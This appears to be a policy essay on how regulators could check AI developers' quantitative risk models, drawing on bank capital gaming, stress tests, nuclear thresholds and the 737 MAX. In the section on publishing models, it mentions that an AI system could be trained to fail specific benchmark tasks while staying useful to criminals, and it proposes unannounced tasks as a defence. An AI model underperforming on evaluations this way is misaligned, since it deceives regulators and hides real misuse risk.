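A human reviewer may take months, so a regulator might give the file to a language model instead. The regulator would need to know the language model's hit rate (the share of real errors it finds) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound inputs it wrongly objects to). SaferAI tested a human reviewer by secretly falsifying some of the numbers it sent. The same test would work just as well on a language model, and could use far more errors because a language model doesn't get tired.

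The false alarm rate matters as well as the catch rate because most inputs will be correct. Suppose a file has 200 inputs, 10 of which are wrong, and a language model catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 10% of the others. It flags 27 inputs, of which only 8 are wrong. Somebody checking a written risk report would have to investigate all 27. If the file is runnable, the language model can propose a replacement value for each input it flagged and rerun the calculation. If only five of the 27 changes could take the result across the limit, alone or together with the others, a person can start with those.

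Planting wrong numbers in a risk model tests only whether the reviewer can spot bad inputs. The regulator could also delete a scenario to see whether the reviewer asks for it, or replace a correct formula with one that treats linked steps as independent to see whether the reviewer notices the structural error. A language model might be good at spotting wrong numbers but bad at noticing missing scenarios and faulty formulas, and a single overall score would not show this difference.

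The regulator should also avoid checking the developer's estimates with the language model that supplied them, because it may rate the numbers as plausible for the same reasons it produced them.

### What a review costs

The effort a review takes depends mostly on the size of the file and how much the reviewers have to reconstruct. titotal reviewed the AI 2027 forecast in their spare time, and the project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, even though there was no calculation to rerun. At an assumed $15,000 a month per reviewer, that would cost $60,000, six times what SaferAI spent on an expert panel for one scenario. ASSURANCE involved seven teams and two coordinating institutes and took three years. The 6,000 runs of CovidSim needed a supercomputer.

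Any large AI developer and most governments could afford a $60,000 review. A university group or a small charity could perhaps afford one a year. Volunteers cost less, but they choose what to review. For example, titotal had been content to ignore *AI 2027* and examined it only because it kept spreading. A risk model that never becomes famous won't attract that kind of attention, and volunteers can't examine a confidential one.

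For those files, the regulator has to employ reviewers or make the developer pay for them. If the developer pays, it would be better for the regulator to collect a fee and pick the reviewers than for the developer to hire its own. The regulator could also reduce the cost by asking for the sensitivity analysis along with the file. The reviewers would then start with the developer's account of which inputs could change the decision, and could spend their time on wider ranges, different model structures and the scenarios on their own list.

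## How assumptions are bent to give the wanted answer

Reviewers who concentrate on the few inputs that could change a decision may miss a distortion spread thinly over all of them. In the invented example, an AI system raises the expected yearly loss from one kind of cyber attack to $12.96 million, and the limit is $10 million. The calculation multiplies seven inputs. A developer who wants a lower answer could reduce each of them by 5%:

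| Input | Original | Reduced by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 60 | 57 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 30 | 28.5 |
| Chance of passing step 1 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Chance of passing step 2 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Chance of passing step 3 | 0.3 | 0.285 |
| Chance of passing step 4 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$12.96 million** | **$9.05 million** |

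Lowering each of the seven factors by 5% cuts the loss by 30%, because $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$. Nobody could object to any single change, since the evidence isn't good enough to tell 60 attackers from 57.

Honest mistakes of this size would mostly cancel out. If each input were equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low, the total would typically be wrong by about 13%, and all seven inputs would be too low in only one file in 128. A regulator with its own estimates could therefore look for files in which every input is wrong in the developer's favour. But the developer needs to understate only six of the seven to get under the limit, and at least six would be too low in one honest file in 16. The pattern is therefore a reason to ask questions but is far from proof that the developer bent the inputs.

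There are other ways to lower the result, and each of them is easy to defend:

- Leave out a scenario. The attack through a software supplier in the previous section would have added $1 million.
- Choose a favourable period. Suppose attackers made 20, 22, 24, 38 and 46 attempts each in the past five years. The average is 30, but a developer who sets aside the last two years as unusual gets 22, and the loss falls to $9.5 million. The choice of which dams to count had a similar effect in the Oconee dispute.
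- Choose a favourable structure. Treating all attackers as alike gives $12.96 million, while separating the skilled from the unskilled gives $27.9 million. The developer can say that it prefers the simpler version.
- Stop revising once the result is acceptable.

Selective error-checking can bias an estimate without any dishonesty. Suppose a draft contains six mistakes, three that each add $1 million to the result and three that each subtract $1 million. They cancel, so the draft's $12.96 million is correct. The team sees that the result is over the limit, looks only for mistakes that raise it, corrects those three and submits $9.96 million. Each correction is valid, but the estimate is now $3 million too low.

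### German banks' estimates of their own risk

The best evidence of how much this happens in practice comes from banking, where regulators let large banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital they need. Capital is, roughly, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and banks usually want to hold less of it because it is expensive. Under the 1988 international agreement Basel I, banks had to hold €8 of capital for every €100 they lent to a company without collateral, however risky the company was. This encouraged them to lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest. From 2007, the Basel II agreement let banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and hold less capital against loans to those they judged safer.

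Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's gradual introduction of the new rules as a natural experiment. Banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the risk models. In the meantime, the same bank estimated default risk for loans in both approved and unapproved portfolios, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected its capital requirement. A company that defaults on one loan usually defaults on all of them, so two banks that lend to the same company should arrive at about the same estimate. The researchers could therefore compare an estimate that affected a bank's capital requirement with one that didn't, for the same company in the same year.

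Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 used their own risk models. Their estimates for the same company were 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected capital. The averages for all the loans of these 45 banks, from 2008 to 2012, show the same bias:

| | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
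| Interest rate charged | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they had described to their supervisor as safer. This suggests they knew these loans were riskier, although Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only a small part of their sample.

The bias was also larger where the banks had more to gain. Banks short of capital underestimated defaults the most, while the group with the most capital overestimated them. The bias was greatest for the companies that banks rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. In the safest quarter of loans, the banks estimated a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. The researchers calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans if the requirement had been based on actual default rates.

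Part of the gap in the safest quarter of loans would appear even if every estimate were honest, because the loans with the lowest estimates would include many whose risk a bank had underestimated by accident. But if the estimates were honest, the banks should also have overestimated defaults in the riskiest quarter. Instead, actual defaults there were 1.2 times the estimate.

The bias was mainly in estimates for loans the banks made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans hardly changed when those loans moved to the new approach, so the banks do not seem to have altered old numbers. A sudden drop in existing estimates would have alerted supervisors. With a new borrower, a bank could follow an approved formula and still ignore bad news that required judgement, such as signs of poor management.

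The banks' low risk estimates may also have an innocent explanation. Companies may borrow from whichever bank most underestimates their risk, so a bank tends to win the loans it has misjudged. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, although they think the interest rates are evidence against it, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. A developer could produce the same effect by asking three consultants how they would estimate the risk and hiring the most optimistic one.

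All of this happened under supervision. Banks had to use a risk model internally for three years before supervisors would approve it, and had to validate it every year afterwards. But many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors examined them one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates. Evidence of bias that was clear across 45 banks would have been much weaker in any single file.

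### Different banks, the same loans

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in the United States. It used data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, so each bank has to estimate the same borrower's chance of default at the same time. The data covered fifteen very large banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, by as much as one percentage point on average across a portfolio, which is a big difference when the typical loan had an estimated default risk of 0.7%. The lower estimates could improve a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third.

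To test whether banks with little capital are just less cautious and believe their own low estimates, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained, and it was stronger for borrowers without publicly traded shares, about whom outsiders know less.

Plosser and Santos found more bias in loans to risky borrowers, while Behn and colleagues found more in loans to safe ones, and both explain their result by the same curve in the capital rules. Under that curve, a bank must cut its risk estimate more on a risky loan than on a safe one to save the same amount of capital. Both findings could be true, since a change that is large in percentage points can be small in proportion. But an explanation of banks' motives that fits either result gets only limited support from each.

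Comparing firms also reveals many differences in their estimates that have nothing to do with incentives. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks gave substantially different default estimates for the same loans, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low. A regulator who treated every low estimate as shading would usually be mistaking ordinary disagreement for bias.

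Researchers can compare the trading risk that banks report with their losses soon afterwards. Banks report a value at risk (VaR), a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate bank should exceed its VaR 0.63 times a quarter on average. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Over the whole period, these banks exceeded their VaR an average of 0.54 times a quarter, close to the expected rate. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. A test over the whole period would therefore have passed these risk models, even though they understated risk during the crisis.

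Banks also had more breaches after losing capital, with 1.17 more in the quarter after a fall of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation). The crisis alone could have caused this if the banks with the worst risk models also lost the most capital. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of a threshold in the penalties. A bank faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement once it has five breaches in a year, and after that it has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with five breaches may have a slightly worse risk model than a bank with four, but that would hardly explain such a large difference.

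Several of the routes listed above lead to a lower VaR. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied with the simulation method, how long a bank assumed it would hold its positions, and how much past data it used. They also found that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012, people inside JPMorgan Chase argued for a lower risk estimate. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of surplus deposits, made enormous bets on credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts) and lost at least $6.2 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes the case, drawing on nearly 90,000 documents.

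The office had a large financial interest in the choice of risk model, and one manager wrote, "We need to win on the methodology." In January 2012 a trader's presentation put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard risk model and $20.9 billion under one the office had developed itself. The office expected to spend $590 million shrinking the portfolio if the standard model was used, but possibly as little as $100 million if its own model was used.

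The office had more success with VaR. According to a passage of the Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), the office's analysts decided that the existing VaR model overstated the risk. In late January, while the office was over its VaR limit, the bank hurriedly adopted a replacement without the approval it should have obtained from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

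Replacing a risk model that is too cautious is legitimate, and a breached limit is a natural reason to look at one again. But the person who had developed the replacement also ran it, and it depended on someone uploading trading data by hand every day. It also contained an error that probably halved its measure of how much prices moved, and so lowered the VaR. The office had looked hard for reasons why the old figure was too high, but missed this error. The bank went back to the old version in May.

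A separate estimate of how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets did give a warning. It rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion in late February. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". The head of the bank's model risk group replied that the latest increase was simply due to the portfolio having grown by $33 billion. The subcommittee concluded that the warning came early enough to have prevented the disastrous trades of late March. The figure was so close to the eventual loss partly by coincidence, since it described a one-in-100 outcome and wasn't a forecast.

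The office's lead analyst then stopped attacking the formula and pressed for a system to "optimize" which positions went through which risk model. An AI developer could do something similar in its file by moving a dangerous use of its AI system into a category whose calculation gives a lower risk estimate.

### Limits on what a bank's own model can save

Behn and colleagues describe two kinds of floor in the changes to international banking rules agreed in 2017 as part of Basel III. An input floor stops a bank from entering a default estimate below a set minimum. An output floor limits how far a bank's own risk model can reduce its required capital below the level set by the standard approach. The rules also specify in more detail how banks must make their estimates. The European Central Bank began reviewing approved risk models in 2017, with about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations.

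An output floor would be easy to apply to the invented example. Suppose the regulator's deliberately cautious standard calculation gives $15 million, and a developer's own file can reduce this by at most 20%. Any result below $12 million then counts as $12 million. The developer who shaded the loss to $9.05 million gains nothing from going below $12 million. But a developer whose safeguards really reduce the loss to $6 million is also assigned $12 million, which is over the limit. The rule gives that developer little reason to build such safeguards, just as Basel I gave banks little reason to prefer safe companies.

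Behn and colleagues doubt that even having supervisors write the risk models would solve the problem, because banks would change their behaviour to suit those models too.

### If the regulator publishes its model

A regulator worried about this might keep its calculation secret. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did so for years with its stress tests, which estimate how large banks would fare in an imaginary recession. It uses the results to set part of each bank's capital requirement. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that until 2018 the Fed described its models only broadly. From 2019 it released more about certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loans, but it still didn't reveal the models fully.

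*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses mathematically whether a regulator should show banks the model it uses to test them. In the paper's setting, banks game a model they can see. For example, if the model treats two kinds of loan as equally risky when one is riskier and pays more, banks will buy more of the riskier kind. If the model is secret, though, banks can't tell what would fail the test and may avoid investments that would benefit society. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. Even so, some disclosure may be the better policy, for instance if banks have a large appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. The second reason would not apply to AI developers, because a serious safety lapse at one could do enormous damage.

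Two arguments for openness don't depend on how banks invest. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that outsiders can't check the accuracy of a secret model. Guynn argues that secrecy will eventually undermine the Federal Reserve's legitimacy, and would allow it only for narrow purposes such as preventing a financial panic. Both arguments apply to a regulator that wants developers to open their files for inspection.

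The Federal Reserve has now chosen to disclose its stress-test models. Hintze (2026) attributes the change to a 2024 lawsuit alleging that opaque models made the results volatile and sometimes unfair. In October 2025, staff asked the board to publish the models for public comment (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, 2025). The public could also comment on each year's scenarios and on material changes to the models (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing*, 2025). The board still ran a test in 2026, using a scenario in which unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by about 30%. But it left banks' capital requirements unchanged until the comments were in, so that it could first correct any deficiencies in its models (RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*,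 2026).

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The board will also average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) adds that the averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only models on which the public has commented. The board expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level. Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests and the banks' resilience. It is too early to tell whether he is right. If banks learn to game the published models, their test results will improve without the banks becoming more resilient, and only a real recession will show this.

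Under the rules, banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count. This is a sensible precaution because it makes it harder to arrange a portfolio to suit one of the shocks.

In SaferAI's cyber models, the inputs depend on the hardest benchmark task that an AI system can solve. A developer who knows the tasks could train its system to fail those particular ones while leaving it just as useful to a criminal. To guard against this, a regulator could publish the formulas and baseline figures, but choose and reveal new test tasks only after the developer has finished the system. Outsiders could still check the calculation, and the developer would not know in advance which tasks to train its system to fail.

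### Which checks would work for AI

A regulator can fix some of the inputs even without a large industry or a record of losses. In the invented example, it might fix the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack, which it can estimate as well as the developer can. If the developer then lowers each of the other five inputs by 5%, the result is $10.03 million, just over the limit, but lowering them by 6% gives $9.51 million. So fixing a few inputs doesn't prevent shading, but it forces the developer to change the rest by more. If only one input were left free, the developer would have to lower it by 23%, which a reviewer should notice. But politicians may press the regulator to change the fixed numbers, as they have with the social cost of carbon, the official estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

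Comparing risk estimates across firms will be harder for AI than for banks. Plosser and Santos had fifteen banks rating the same loans, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and each assesses its own. The regulator could describe an imaginary AI system, with a set of test scores, and ask every developer to calculate the system's risk, much as Britain's financial regulator once did with an imaginary portfolio of loans. But with three developers, the median is just one company's answer. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks may start to report what they expect other banks to report, and three AI companies could do that very easily.

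A better idea is to compare a developer's risk model with the claims it makes about its systems for other purposes. The German study did something similar with banks, which revealed that they had understated risk by charging high interest on loans they had called safe. If an AI company tells customers that a system doubles the speed of security testing, but its risk model assumes that attackers work only 10% faster, the regulator should ask why. There may be a good answer, since criminals and security teams do different work. The regulator can make this comparison with only one developer and without waiting for a catastrophe.

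The JPMorgan case supports logging every change to the file, along with the reason for the change and its effect on the result. The subcommittee recommended investigating risk models that substantially lower the estimate of risk. A regulator could require an independent review of any change, or series of changes, that lowers the result by more than 10%, and require the reviewer to search equally hard for mistakes whose correction would raise it. In the example with six mistakes, the log would show three corrections that all lowered the loss and a final result just below the limit. Someone could still evade the log by trying different values in a private copy and entering only the last one. For inputs that come from experts, the regulator can prevent this by collecting the answers directly from them.

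Back-testing, which compares past predictions with what happened, works less well for AI than for banks. Even banks, which have about 250 trading days a year to test, can understate their risk somewhat without being penalized. If daily results follow a bell curve, an honest bank's losses will exceed its VaR 2.5 times a year on average. If a bank reports a VaR 10% too low, its losses will exceed that figure about 4.5 times a year, so about half the time it will stay below the five breaches that trigger a penalty. Only large understatements are obvious, such as reporting half the true VaR, which leads to around 30 breaches a year.

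Banks can also weaken the test by choosing what to count. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their risk models on profits that included fees and commissions. Suppose a bank with a VaR of $9 million loses $10 million on its positions but earns $2 million in fees. It records a loss of $8 million and no breach. An AI developer that counted only the misuse its own monitoring had caught would make the same kind of mistake. In any case, regulators could back-test only the developer's predictions about common events, not those about catastrophes.

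Penalties have to outweigh the gain from shading. If an early launch is worth $100 million to a developer, and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of detecting a shaded file, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. Begley and colleagues argue that banks under-report when capital is scarce because they save money at once and pay any penalty later, when it may be easier to afford. A developer racing a competitor to launch has a similar incentive, so an automatic delay would probably deter it more than a fine two years later. And if the regulator waits for a catastrophe to prove the estimate wrong, the company may no longer be able to pay. The regulator would do better to penalise things it can prove beforehand, such as an unlogged change or an expert's answer that the developer discarded without saying so.

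### Whether prose is harder to bend

A developer who describes risk in prose may not have to bend any assumptions, because "low" could describe an expected loss of $9.05 million or $12.96 million, and the developer doesn't have to say which. Prose is therefore easier to bend than a calculation, and the bending is much harder to detect. Behn and colleagues could measure the German banks' bias only because they had hundreds of thousands of numbers from the banks to compare with actual defaults.

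The best argument on the other side is that a number tied to a limit gives people a precise target. The German banks' estimates were slightly too high, if anything, when they had no effect on the banks' capital, and the bias appeared in the estimates that cost the banks money. A verbal rating can create the same temptation if a release depends on it, but a company that needs a rating of "low" doesn't know exactly how far it has to bend its assumptions, while one that needs an estimate of $10 million does.

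A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting risk models for a year or two before setting any limit on their results. Developers would have less reason to bias these early models, although they might expect a limit to follow. Once the limit applied, the regulator could compare the new models with the early ones and ask about any input that developers had lowered without new evidence.

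## Setting a limit, deciding by it, and what the law now asks

So far the invented example has used a limit of $10 million on the expected yearly loss, with no explanation of where that figure came from or how strictly a regulator would apply it. American nuclear regulators have used limits like this for decades, and they apply them less strictly than one might expect.

### The reactor benchmark

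Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, the risk from a reactor should be no more than 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Plant engineers can't easily calculate that, so the agency uses a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years as a proxy. At that rate, a hundred reactors would average one damaged core per century.

Plant owners often ask to change something, such as how frequently they test a pump. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how much extra risk the staff will consider:

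| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Will the staff consider the change? |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Yes, usually without a figure for the plant's total |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Not normally |

Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000, and the change would add 3 in a million. The new total would be 5.3 in 100,000, so the staff would consider the request. They would normally turn away the same request from a plant whose total was 2 in 10,000. Separate limits that are ten times stricter apply to accidents that release a lot of radioactivity early.

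Limiting the total as well as the increase matters because small increases add up. Fifty changes that each add 0.9 in a million would together add 4.5 in 100,000, so the NRC also has owners track the cumulative effect.

Meeting the numerical limit is only one of five conditions. The change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), leave several layers of defence in place, and preserve safety margins. The owner must also monitor its effects. An owner who calculates that a backup system hardly affects the risk may still have to keep it. The fixed requirements protect the public if the calculation is wrong or leaves something out. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to protect their systems from theft whatever the risk model shows.

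The NRC calls the boundaries in the table "indicative". Its staff look harder at a request as the result approaches a boundary, and an owner whose result is over a boundary can argue that the calculation was too pessimistic. But owners who approve their own changes don't get this flexibility, and must go to the NRC if a result exceeds the guidelines. AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so this stricter rule is the closer precedent for them.

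### Mean, median or high percentile

A Monte Carlo simulation produces a range of results, and someone has to choose which point in the range to compare with the limit. Suppose the expected yearly loss is as likely to be above $5 million as below it, and there is a 5% chance that it is more than ten times as high. If the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, a common assumption for quantities that could be wrong by a large factor, then:

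$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$

Here *σ* measures the width of the range and equals ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.4, so the mean is $13.3 million. With a limit of $10 million, the AI system passes if the limit applies to the median and fails if it applies to the mean or the 95th percentile. The table shows the results for narrower and wider ranges.

| 95th percentile divided by median | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
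|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5 million | $6.2 million | $15 million |
| 10 | $5 million | $13.3 million | $50 million |
| 100 | $5 million | $252 million | $500 million |

A regulator who set the limit on the median would ignore the uncertainty in the estimates. All three would pass, including the one with a 5% chance that the loss exceeds $500 million a year.

The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines. Because the mean rises with uncertainty, developers have a good incentive to collect better evidence, but they can also lower the mean by claiming more confidence than they have. Another weakness is that, in the bottom row of the table, about 88% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of the range, where the evidence is thinnest.

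A limit on a high percentile depends less on these extremes, but it leaves out everything beyond that percentile. If there is a 96% chance that the expected loss is $1 million and a 4% chance that it is $10 billion, the 95th percentile is $1 million, while the mean is about $401 million. A percentile alone would be a poor rule for catastrophic risks, where the extremes matter most. The mean is the better default, provided the reviewers set the ranges.

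Owners must also test alternative assumptions, because no choice of mean or percentile accounts for doubts about the model's structure. The NRC requires this only for alternatives that experts broadly accept and that have at least as sound a technical basis as the owner's assumption. Experts agree so little about AI risk that a developer could use that rule to dismiss nearly every alternative.

### Limits for AI systems

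Most AI developers use capability thresholds, which means they add safeguards once an AI system can do certain things. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for using both.

Their main argument for risk thresholds is that harm is what society cares about. How much damage a capability does depends partly on whether criminals can get access to it and how strong defences are, so a dangerous capability may do less damage than a modest one. The same limit, in deaths or dollars, can also apply to both cyber attacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one field than in another. And if the limit is fixed in advance, a company can't see its risk estimate first and then decide that much risk is acceptable.

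Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose technology, and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as capital rules did for German banks. Somebody also has to decide how much harm to accept, and other industries offer little guidance. They cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They answer that developers already make this choice, without stating it, whenever they release an AI system. That is a convincing reason to discuss the limit openly, though it doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

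They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. SaferAI's experts already estimate the inputs this approach needs, for five levels of test difficulty. Suppose the resulting losses, from the easiest level to the hardest, are $5 million, $7 million, $9 million, $13 million and $24 million. With a limit of $10 million, the developer would have to add safeguards before releasing any AI system that can solve tasks at the fourth level, or at the third if the regulator wants a margin for error.

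One advantage is that experts can make the estimates before anyone knows how the next AI system will score, so the developer doesn't yet know which inputs it would need to skew. A disadvantage is that the threshold can go out of date even if test scores don't change. If the number of attackers doubled, the loss at the third level would be $18 million, and the threshold would be in the wrong place. A regulator could notice this only if it had the risk model behind the threshold.

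Koessler and colleagues usually want the limit to apply to the harm that AI adds, measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it is unclear what baseline to measure the added harm against. If each new AI system is compared with those already on the market, five releases could each add $9 million to the yearly loss and stay under a $10 million limit, while the total rose by $45 million. A limit on the total, like the NRC's second limit, would catch this increase.

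Developers have done little to define either kind of risk limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance.

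The researchers are from SaferAI and used a standard that one of them had helped write, so the low scores partly reflect how much SaferAI values explicit risk tolerances. They also scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Even so, the most detailed risk reports of 2026 showed little sign of change. Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%, was still rating its risks with words like "low" in August.

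### The 737 MAX estimate

Koessler and colleagues hope that a threshold will make people act on an estimate. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an alarming estimate but let the aircraft concerned keep flying.

That October, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor led its automatic control software, MCAS, to push the nose down. The FAA issued a directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, and finished a risk estimate on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. In the estimate, which the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee later published, the FAA's analysts expected more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, even with the directive in force, unless Boeing fixed the software. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and did not ground the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed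 in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The committee divided 15 crashes by 30 years and described the estimate as one crash every two years. This overstates the immediate danger implied by the estimate, because the analysts had assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, which gives the period as 45 years, notes that fewer than 400 were flying. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years of service. At that rate, the chance of a crash among 387 aircraft flying for the eight months until July would be about 1 in 37.

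An official might have thought that risk tolerable for a few months, but it was far above what the FAA's standard allows for new designs. Koessler and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that prevent a safe landing. If an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the estimate is one crash in about 29 million flight-hours, a rate 35 times the limit. But that limit applies to the approval of designs, and the decision in December was whether to ground aircraft already in service.

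The estimate also depended heavily on the analysts' doubtful assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. The committee thought this much too optimistic, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Anyone with the calculation could have changed the failure rate from one pilot in 100 to one in ten and found within a minute that, if crashes rose in proportion, the chance of a crash before July would have been roughly one in four.

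It isn't clear how many senior people saw the estimate. The analysts presented it to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details, and the FAA would not tell the committee which of its leaders had known about it. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that the agency said it had used the estimate to validate the pilot directive. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the crash in Ethiopia and a second assessment.

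A regulator can avoid this without basing its decision on a number alone. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or its regulator, who might be able to veto a release. The FAA could similarly have required any estimate above a 1-in-100 chance of a crash before the repair to go to the head of the agency, who would then either ground the aircraft or sign a written explanation for not doing so. The head might still have kept the 737 MAX flying, but would have had to read the estimate and defend the assumption about pilots.

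### What developers must hand over

The new AI laws mostly require developers to describe their assessments of risk, and a description in prose will usually do.

In the European Union, developers of the largest general-purpose AI systems must assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can show compliance by signing the AI Act's Code of Practice, under which it gives the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management. Koessler and colleagues quote a provision of the Act requiring measures to take the "severity and probability" of the risks into account. This provision comes closer to a risk model than a rule about capabilities would, but it doesn't itself call for a calculation, and a developer could describe severity and probability in words.

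California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown (2025) lists what they must also publish with each new system, including their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their AI systems internally, normally every three months. A prose summary satisfies the law, and nobody outside the company receives a risk model they can run. A California Assembly committee had wanted annual audits from 2030, which would have given the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them.

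New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same basic template as the California and Illinois laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so prose will probably satisfy it too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California has an equivalent of the audits Illinois will require.

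Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, goes furthest. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an AI system will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition quantifies severity but describes likelihood only as "material". The law requires developers to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk, but not to state how much risk those thresholds allow.

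Developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify their claims. This requirement could lead to runnable risk models, but the Act doesn't specify the format, and a data file with a "risk" field set to "low" would also be machine-readable.

From 2028 each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. An auditor could probably insist on seeing the developer's risk model if there is one, but can't make the developer build one. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes and copies.

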